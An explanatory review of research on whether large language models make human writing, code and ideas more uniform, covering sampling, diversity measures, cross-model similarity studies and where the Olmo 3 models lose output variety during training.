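# Do language models make writing, code and research more alike?

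## What "average" output means and how sameness is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use them to draft essays, write code and plan research. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani point out that a few models now write for hundreds of millions of people, and they fear that human language and reasoning will grow more uniform as a result. Researchers use the term "homogenisation" for a fall in the differences between the outputs of many people, or of many runs of a model.

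A stronger version of the criticism is that the way models work makes their output average. In a preprint of the same article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) wrote that next-token prediction "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers". The published version is less categorical. This description of prediction is mistaken, and the word "average" mixes up several claims that need separate evidence.

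### Prediction and sampling

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) pictures the result as a tree in which every possible next token opens a new branch, so that the model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Each answer is only one path through the tree, so measuring how varied a model's output is requires drawing many answers.

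A setting called temperature changes the token probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. As the temperature nears zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Two other common settings drop unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

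So a user can make a model repeat its likeliest answer, but training on prediction does not have that effect by itself. During training, the model receives real text and a penalty, called the loss, at each token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out the standard result that minimising the average loss means matching the distribution of the training data.

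A language model that predicts well reproduces the range of its training text, with common and rare continuations in their proper proportions. It does not produce their mean, and it is hard to see what the mean of several sentences would be. Suppose that in the training text "Time is a" is followed by *river* 50% of the time, *thief* 30% and *weaver* 20%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03. A model that favors the most common word, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, has an average loss of 1.59. A model that gave *river* a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time *thief* came up. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) makes the same point with a chatbot that always replies "I don't know".

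Tests on real models mostly support this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same, and checked whether the share of the largest group matched the rate at which that answer was correct. The two nearly always matched when models trained only on prediction answered directly. An answer with 70% of the draws, for example, was right about 70% of the time. Their explanation is that if such an answer were right only 60% of the time, a simple downward adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have made it. The questions were trivia and maths with one right answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about style or opinion.

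Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied longer passages and found that text from models trained only on prediction was too unpredictable, the opposite of the charge that models are too predictable. The text became more unpredictable as it went on because small mistakes accumulated. Lowering the temperature or cutting off rare tokens corrects this but makes the text less diverse.

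A model learns the range of its training data, in which, as Sourati and colleagues note, dominant languages and ideologies are overrepresented. The range of its output also depends on the prompt, and some prompts draw narrow output even from a model trained only to predict text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked the prediction-only version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time, and its comparisons ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of the completions compared time to a river.

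### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, usually in three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen example answers to instructions. The loss is the same as before, so the model again learns to match a range of text, this time the range found in the examples.

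In preference training, people, or models used in their place, compare answers, and the model learns to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by rewarding answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the ranked answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model tries answers, and training reinforces those that pass. For code, the check can be a unit test, a small program that tests whether other code works.

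Preference training and RLVR no longer train a model to match a range of answers, and the model can raise its average score by moving probability onto a few high-scoring ones. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and fine-tuned versions had fairly accurate probabilities, but the version further trained with DPO was much less accurate. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a model concentrating its probability on one or a few of many acceptable answers, though Rios-Sialer notes that they use the term loosely.

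### What people mean by "average"

Calling a model's output "average" may mean that its answers differ little from one another, which is a claim about spread. It may also mean that the answers are centred where human answers are, which is a claim that the shift, or distance between the two centres, is zero.

How similar answers are to one another is separate from how typical they are. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked each of 105 models 96 questions that called for one-word answers, up to eight times per question. Asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. That is a very small spread, yet "serendipity" ranks only 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words they gave. (Frequency is an imperfect comparison, since people asked for a word might not pick a common one either.) Asked for a country, the models gave answers that differed from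 people's but were no less varied. In an older survey of American students, 66% named the United States first. The models named it only twice in 820 answers, and otherwise named Japan, France, Canada and others.

Spread and shift can also change together. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared human and model feedback on student essays and found that the models' comments were more alike than the human ones and also different in kind. Corrections made up 25% of human comments and 56% of the models', while commands made up 47% and 73%.

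"Average" can also mean middling quality, which is separate from sameness. A hundred good essays that make the same argument are alike but not mediocre. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes how help from a model could improve each person's work while reducing the variation between people. Output can also be diverse but bad. Tevet and Berant give the example of a model that picks every word with equal probability, which is as diverse as a model can be but writes gibberish.

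Texts can converge in form (wording, naming and layout) or in content (the idea, claim or method). Tevet and Berant had people write sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set gave the same message in different words, including "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Another included replies with different meanings, such as "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but counting distinct word sequences did not separate them. Tevet and Berant also concluded that raising a model's temperature mostly varies the form. Texts can also share a form but differ in content, as laboratory reports do when they present different findings under the same headings.

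Even two measures of form can give opposite results. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that every model tested used a less varied set of sentence constructions than human journalists did, while all but one used a more varied set of word types.

### Where sameness can appear

Sameness can be measured across repeated runs of one model, which is simplest, or across different models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, call sameness within one model intra-model repetition and sameness between models inter-model homogeneity. Either can occur without the other. In Parikh's survey, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, while the usual answer among models was cheddar. Its own answers did not vary, but they added variety across models. Conversely, if every model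 drew from the same wide range of answers, each model's answers would vary, but a user would gain no variety by switching between models.

Repetitive model output does not necessarily make users' work repetitive, because people supply their own prompts and facts and edit what they get. Even with a varied model, users' work may become more alike if the model's range is narrower than the range among its users.

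Sameness can also be measured across a culture over time. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which people absorb the phrasing and ideas of models, and the resulting text is used to train later models. A single experiment cannot establish that this loop exists. Doing so requires records from before and after the models arrived, and some way to rule out other causes of the change.

Monoculture means that many people or systems rely on the same component or source, so their errors coincide. It differs from homogenisation, and either can occur without the other. A thousand firms can use one model for different jobs and produce nothing alike, yet all inherit the same flaw. People can also produce the same thing without a common supplier. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), for example, traces the comparison of time to a river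 back to Heraclitus. The two problems can occur together when someone combines several models in the hope of independent answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may add little variety if the models' training overlaps.

### Counting different answers

Variety is easy to calculate when answers fall into clear categories. The three metaphors above have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two draws differ 62% of the time. The effective number of answers is 1 divided by 0.38, or about 2.6, which means that about 2.6 equally likely answers would give the same variety.

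| | River | Thief | Weaver | Two draws differ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 62% | 2.6 |
| After sharpening | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 18% | 1.2 |

All three answers are still possible after sharpening, but someone who asks twice will usually get the same one.

The measure is old, and ecologists use it for species. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes that the sum of squares is also the Herfindahl index in economics, and that its inverse is an index in political science. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) states the basic requirement that N equally common and completely different items should score N. Another formula, the exponential of the Shannon entropy, also meets this requirement and gives more weight to rare answers. In the example, its value is 2.8 before sharpening and 1.5 after. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses this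 formula to measure content, by applying it to the distinct claims in models' answers.

Parikh gave each model one vote in each of 14 categories, such as trees and tools, and found an effective number of 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

A single number cannot show the shape of a distribution. The effective number is 2 for two equally likely answers, but it is also about 2 when one answer has 70% of the probability and thirty others have 1% each. It also does not show which answers are common. If *weaver* and *river* swapped probabilities, the effective number would stay at 2.6, although the typical answer had changed.

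### Embedding similarity

No two essays match word for word, and long texts seldom fit neat categories, so researchers often compare them using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. To score a whole set, researchers average the similarity over all pairs, so a set of 50 answers requires 1,225 comparisons.

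Similarity scores are easy to misread as the share of content that answers have in common. Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open questions, and the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-question pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, and of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question. How much is unknown, because the answers with different ideas also came from models, and a shared writing style may have raised their scores. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so their study cannot show whether models vary less than people.

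## Different models giving similar answers to open questions

Jiang and colleagues argue that someone who finds one chatbot's answers repetitive will often get much the same answer from another company's model, an effect they call the "Artificial Hivemind". Later studies support part of this claim. Models agree with one another on open questions more than people do, but the best-known similarity scores exaggerate the effect, and whether models are growing more alike depends on what researchers measure.

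### The hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those with many acceptable answers, and called the resulting 26,070 questions INFINITY-CHAT. More than half ask for creative writing, and about 15% ask for ideas. The main experiment used 100 questions that people had confirmed were open-ended. The researchers ran more than 70 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and reported 25 in detail.

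Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.81. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

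Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each question, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, and they noted that it would be one if no two models' answers overlapped. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 of them. The average of eight is closer to no overlap than to interchangeability, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

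### The metaphors about time

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions and saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and twelve topics, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. They also had a model read each of the 750 answers about time and label what the answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' own models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

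So there was one dominant answer and some rare ones. This corrects the description but suggests little more originality in the models. Among the 617 newer answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of answers was 1.9, slightly less than two equally common metaphors would give. However, the example favoured the hivemind claim, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics.

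The rare answers affect what users can do to get more variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried rewording the request, for example by asking the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

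### Why answers to one question look alike

Two answers to the same question usually share a language, subject, rough length and tone, whoever wrote them, and all of these raise embedding similarity. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that answers to unrelated questions, which share almost none of these features, are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined pairs of answers that express different ideas in reply to the same question. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported 61%, which is two to three times as high. Part of the hivemind effect therefore remains after allowing for the shared question, but a score above 0.8 is poor evidence that any particular pair of answers makes the same point.

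Human answers would make a better baseline, but they are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and discarded it because they suspected that models had written most of the replies.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the alternative uses test, test-takers list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the divergent association task, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett limited their main comparison of models with people to seven models from different companies.

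They measured variety by distance, which is 1 minus embedding similarity, so a higher figure means more varied answers.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, as measured by an automatic score of how far each answer strayed from its prompt. They scored slightly higher than people on two tests and slightly lower on the third. A user who saw only one model's list would have no reason to suspect that the other models' lists were much the same.

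Wenger and Kenett tried to rule out differences of form. When they kept only one-word answers to the alternative uses test, the gap shrank but remained (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). The divergent association task fixes the number of words at ten, so longer lists cannot explain the gap on that task. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the top score raised their figure on the alternative uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Online participants may have used chatbots, but that would have made people's answers look more alike. Other researchers had also collected answers in person before chatbots were common, and those were about as varied as the online participants' answers.

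The seven models make only 21 pairs, and listing uses for a fork is quite different from ordinary writing. But the result is more convincing because Parikh found the same pattern without using embeddings. His survey asked for one-word answers and counted identical words. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" 95% for a tool. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The less common answers were also predictable, with "mustard" making up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup". The one-word format does not seem to be the cause, because "oak" was just as common when Parikh let the models answer at any length.

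### Measuring meaning and form separately

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embedding similarity matches the similarity readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from INFINITY-CHAT on a five-point scale, with three ratings for each pair. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, rated similarity in meaning and in form separately.

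Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the pairs identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. A method that uses the same embedding model but matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other had a correlation of 0.606 with the ratings of meaning. The best predictor of the ratings of form was whether both answers used lists.

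A single similarity score can hide differences between two answers. In one pair, both answers explain a linear graph, which in mathematics is a chain of points joined by lines. The first correctly gives each end point one connection. The second is much shorter and gives every point two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

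These correlations are rough because the sample had only ninety pairs, the raters agreed only modestly about meaning, and Qiu and colleagues left out the most and least similar pairs, which tends to lower a correlation. They also used a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues. Even so, embedding similarity is clearly a weak measure of whether two answers make the same point, and it largely misses differences in presentation.

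Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 18 models, most of them small, with at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 questions. The measures range from sentence matching to vocabulary, grammar, headings and stock phrases. To put them on one scale, they calculated a normalised similarity score for each:

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

"Within" is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same question, and "between" is the distance when the answers come from different models. "Random" is the distance between two answers drawn from the whole pool, nearly always to different questions. N would be 1 if changing the model made no difference, and 0 if answers from different models were as far apart as random pairs.

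| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Embedding similarity gave the highest score of the 25 measures. Qiu and colleagues conclude that different models' answers are similar in meaning but worded differently. The models also differ in how they usually present their answers. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headings 8% of the time, compared with 40% for two answers from different models.

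The score depends on how much the question affects each measure. Changing the question changes an embedding a lot, so the random distance is large and any difference between models looks small by comparison. In the raw figures, though, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model. Stock closing phrases such as "I hope this helps" hardly depend on the question, so their score is low almost regardless of the subject. Qiu and colleagues advise using N only to rank the measures.

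### Whether models are growing more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models became more alike over time, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 INFINITY-CHAT questions and took the alternative uses test, which involved listing uses for ten objects. They sorted the models into nine successive release periods and measured the average distance between models from different companies within each period. This distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternative uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the INFINITY-CHAT questions. Both declines appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models, but the decline was very small on the INFINITY-CHAT questions, which are closer to what people actually ask.

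A falling distance between models can also have two causes. If a model's centre is the average of its answers' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then:

distance between two models = average distance within them + half the squared distance between their centres

The distance between models can therefore fall because each model repeats itself more, even if their typical answers stay just as far apart. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model to each question, so they could not tell whether a smaller distance came from this repetition or from typical answers becoming more alike.

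Qiu and colleagues had many answers from each model, so they could measure variation within a model separately from differences between models. They compared 15 models from five families, with one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Across these releases, the distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, which means the answers became more alike. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14, so the models became less alike on most measures.

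Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, but the distance measured by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Models became more alike in their use of lists and paragraphs, and less alike in vocabulary and in their opening and closing phrases. The distance for closing phrases rose by 169%.

Fifteen small models are weak evidence for a general trend, and the releases differed in size and design as well as date. Many of the 25 measures also concern presentation, so a count of 14 out of 21 does not show that ideas are diverging. But Parikh found no general trend among one-word answers either, after accounting for model tier. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba moved towards the common answers over successive releases, while Anthropic's latest generation moved away from them.

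When a question has many good answers, models from different companies choose the same few more often than people do. For example, five models asked for a metaphor about time will probably all compare it to a river, though in different words. The evidence does not support the strongest version of the hivemind claim, that models are becoming interchangeable. Their answers differ in wording and layout, and findings on whether they are growing more similar are mixed.

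### Possible causes

Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but mention shared data and training on text written by other models as possibilities. In a talk reported by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Jiang attributed the similarity to preference training, often called alignment. The study did not test this explanation, but one of its findings suggests a possible mechanism. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which grade answers during preference training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several equally good answers. It would make different companies' models alike only if their reward models scored answers similarly, which has not been shown.

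Others point to the training data. Wenger told Duke University that commercial models all learn from "the entirety of the internet" and have the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgements with people's, adds similar model designs and overlapping fine-tuning as causes. It calls the sameness "a structural consequence" of how developers build models. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper cites no experiment that isolates any of these factors. Patel and colleagues add distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, often without disclosing it.

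Two results narrow the possible explanations for this similarity. Wenger and Kenett found that five of Meta's Llama models were no more alike, on average, than models from different companies (0.441 against 0.445). If a company's own data and methods were the main source of similarity, the Llama models should have been more alike, although five models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Parikh found that word frequency alone does not explain the similarity. The leading answer took 63% of the total on average, but would have taken 12% if models had chosen among the answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text.

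Fortier and colleagues found that models share some preferences before they are trained as assistants. They gave the "Happy to help" opening to base models from Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI as well as Meta's. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Meta's model most often compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief. Each of the three had a different favourite comparison for nostalgia.

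In a second experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model on about a thousand examples, including some that contained a chosen metaphor. A single example comparing time to a river strengthened the model's existing preference for that metaphor. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and the model used the comparison only after training on five to seven copies. Fine-tuning data shared between companies could therefore most easily spread answers that the models already tend to give. This fits Parikh's finding that open models moved furthest towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

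None of this shows where the original preferences come from. Base models may have learned them from human writing, where people have compared time to a river for centuries, or from chatbot text that was already on the web when developers collected their data. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as two models with the same design that are trained on separate collections of text and then fine-tuned identically.

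## Where the Olmo 3 models lose variety during training

To find out when a model's answers become alike, researchers need copies of it, called checkpoints, from before and after each stage of training. Few developers publish these, but the Allen Institute for AI released them, along with the training data, for Olmo 3, a family of open models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure how much variety each stage removes.

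### Three lines of training

The study covers 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines of models trained from it.

The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers then applied preference training (with DPO) and RLVR.

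The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. The developers started with the fine-tuned Think model and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These examples came from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. Preference training and RLVR again followed.

The RL-Zero line skips fine-tuning and preference training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions earned rewards for different things, such as solving maths problems, writing working code or following formatting instructions.

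Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. Most sets had 500 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. The main measure, semantic variety, is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers. Only final answers counted, so different chains of reasoning that led to the same answer added no variety.

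### Losses at each stage

The table gives the change in variety at each stage, in percentage points, averaged over the 15 task sets. The base model's variety is set at 100%.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

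The Think and Instruct models both end up with about a third of the base model's variety, but they lose it at different stages of training. Preference training reduced variety in the Think line by only 4 points, but this doesn't show that preference training is harmless, because there was little variety left to lose by then.

The Instruct line lost a net 38 points during fine-tuning. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and a second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%, with gains on 13 of the 15 task sets. This is the study's best evidence that the training examples matter, because the same method lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with another. The result also fits how fine-tuning matches a model to its examples, since two teachers with similar training probably write within a narrow range.

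The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, though. One is full of written-out reasoning, and the other includes examples of calling software tools. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from many. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of this kind to future work.

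Other evidence points to the training examples as a cause. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern with the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used to turn one open model into an assistant.

The same paper cites work by Liu that seems to contradict the Think result. Liu found that fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is also one of the 15 task sets in the Olmo study. On those questions, the Instruct line lost 8 points in fine-tuning and 48 in preference training, much as Liu found, while the Think line lost 66 and 13. Which stage reduces variety most therefore depends on the model, and studies that each test a single model should not be expected to agree.

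Not every model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more varied than the target they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

### Reinforcement learning without the other stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but most of them had not become much more useful than the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56% right on the first try and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model acting as judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time, as it would if the two were equally good. A model that changes little in training will naturally keep most of its variety, so this result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model useful without making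 it repetitive.

One exception is a version trained for more steps on code. It scored 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its programs as a whole remained as varied as the base model's. But its correct programs were more alike, with an average distance of 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that narrower rewards reduce variety more. On average, the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the first code version kept 88%. This evidence is weak, because there are only six models and the two code versions differ a lot. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, the first code version kept 56%, while the one trained for longer kept 98%.

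### More varied words, more similar meanings

On open-ended tasks, the answers became more similar in meaning while their wording became more varied. This was clearest in story writing, where the Think model's semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories among 16, computed from embeddings, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Over the same training, a measure of how many different word sequences the stories contained rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories also improved by the judge model's standard, since it preferred them to the base model's 97% of the time.

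This may partly mean that the trained model tells one story in many different words. But the word measure pools all 16 answers, so it also rises when individual answers stop repeating themselves. Base models often fall into loops in long texts, especially at low temperatures, and reducing those loops would raise the score without making any two stories more different. On school maths, the same measure fell instead, from 0.45 to 0.32.

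The fall in semantic variety also calls for caution, because Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity is a weak guide to whether two answers make the same point. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a model that classifies whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The resulting score is 0 when the answers imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to contradict each other.

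On PRISM, a set of questions about values and controversial subjects, the two measures give different results. The Think model's embedding variety fell by 78%, but its contradiction score only fell from 1.09 to 1.04. The Instruct model lost the same share of its embedding variety, and its contradiction score fell to 0.95. The Think model seems to have kept giving answers that conflicted with one another, in texts that were otherwise much the same. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these conflicts were real differences of opinion or incoherence. Either way, the 78% drop in embedding variety does not mean that 78% of the opinions were lost.

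### Turning off the hidden reasoning

A Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could make its answers more alike if the reasoning led to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the Think models went straight to the answer.

Switching reasoning off lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 points, depending on the task, but hardly changed variety on most tasks. On maths, code and value questions, the answers were about as alike as before, or more alike. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the sameness is in the model's learned parameters and that users cannot get variety back by switching reasoning off.

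The paper's own figures for summaries do not fit this conclusion. On one set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's variety doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when it wrote without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. Variety also increased greatly on two sets of news articles. However, the summaries got much worse. On the Reddit posts, the judge preferred them to the reference summaries only 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the added variety may therefore come from mistakes.

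### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Throughout this comparison, a fall in variety may partly reflect the loss of wrong answers. If a base model gives nine wrong answers to a sum and a trained model gives none, the trained model has lost variety that nobody wanted. Answers in six of the task sets can be checked automatically, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure variety both among all answers and among correct answers only. The table below compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

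| Task set | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
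| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was in wrong programs. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it obeys instructions such as a word limit, and nearly all of the variety lost there was in correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different figures for the share of the loss that was in correct answers, notably 38% for MBPP, but they also find that this share is highest on IFEval and lowest on HumanEval.

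The comparison is imperfect because variety among correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model seldom wrote a correct HumanEval program, so its figure comes from the few problems that were easiest for it, which may have fewer possible solutions.

Losing variety among correct answers makes it less useful to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, which is a common way to improve accuracy. Voting like this over 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model already scored 93% and had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both got about 49% right. Voting added 7 points for the Think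 model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

No check can separate good answers from bad ones for stories and value questions, where people are also most likely to want different answers.

### Why preference training concentrates answers

The reason preference training narrows a model can be derived from the goal it sets.

That goal has two parts. The model should earn a high reward, and it should not stray too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was when this stage began. A number β sets how much straying costs. If p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and ref(y) is the reference model's probability, training tries to maximise the average of

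reward(y) − β × log( p(y) / ref(y) )

The averaged second term is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The reward can be moved inside the logarithm, which turns the expression into

−β × log( p(y) / [ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)] )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between p and the distribution in square brackets. It is therefore highest when the two match:

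p(y) is proportional to ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

DPO aims at the same optimum.

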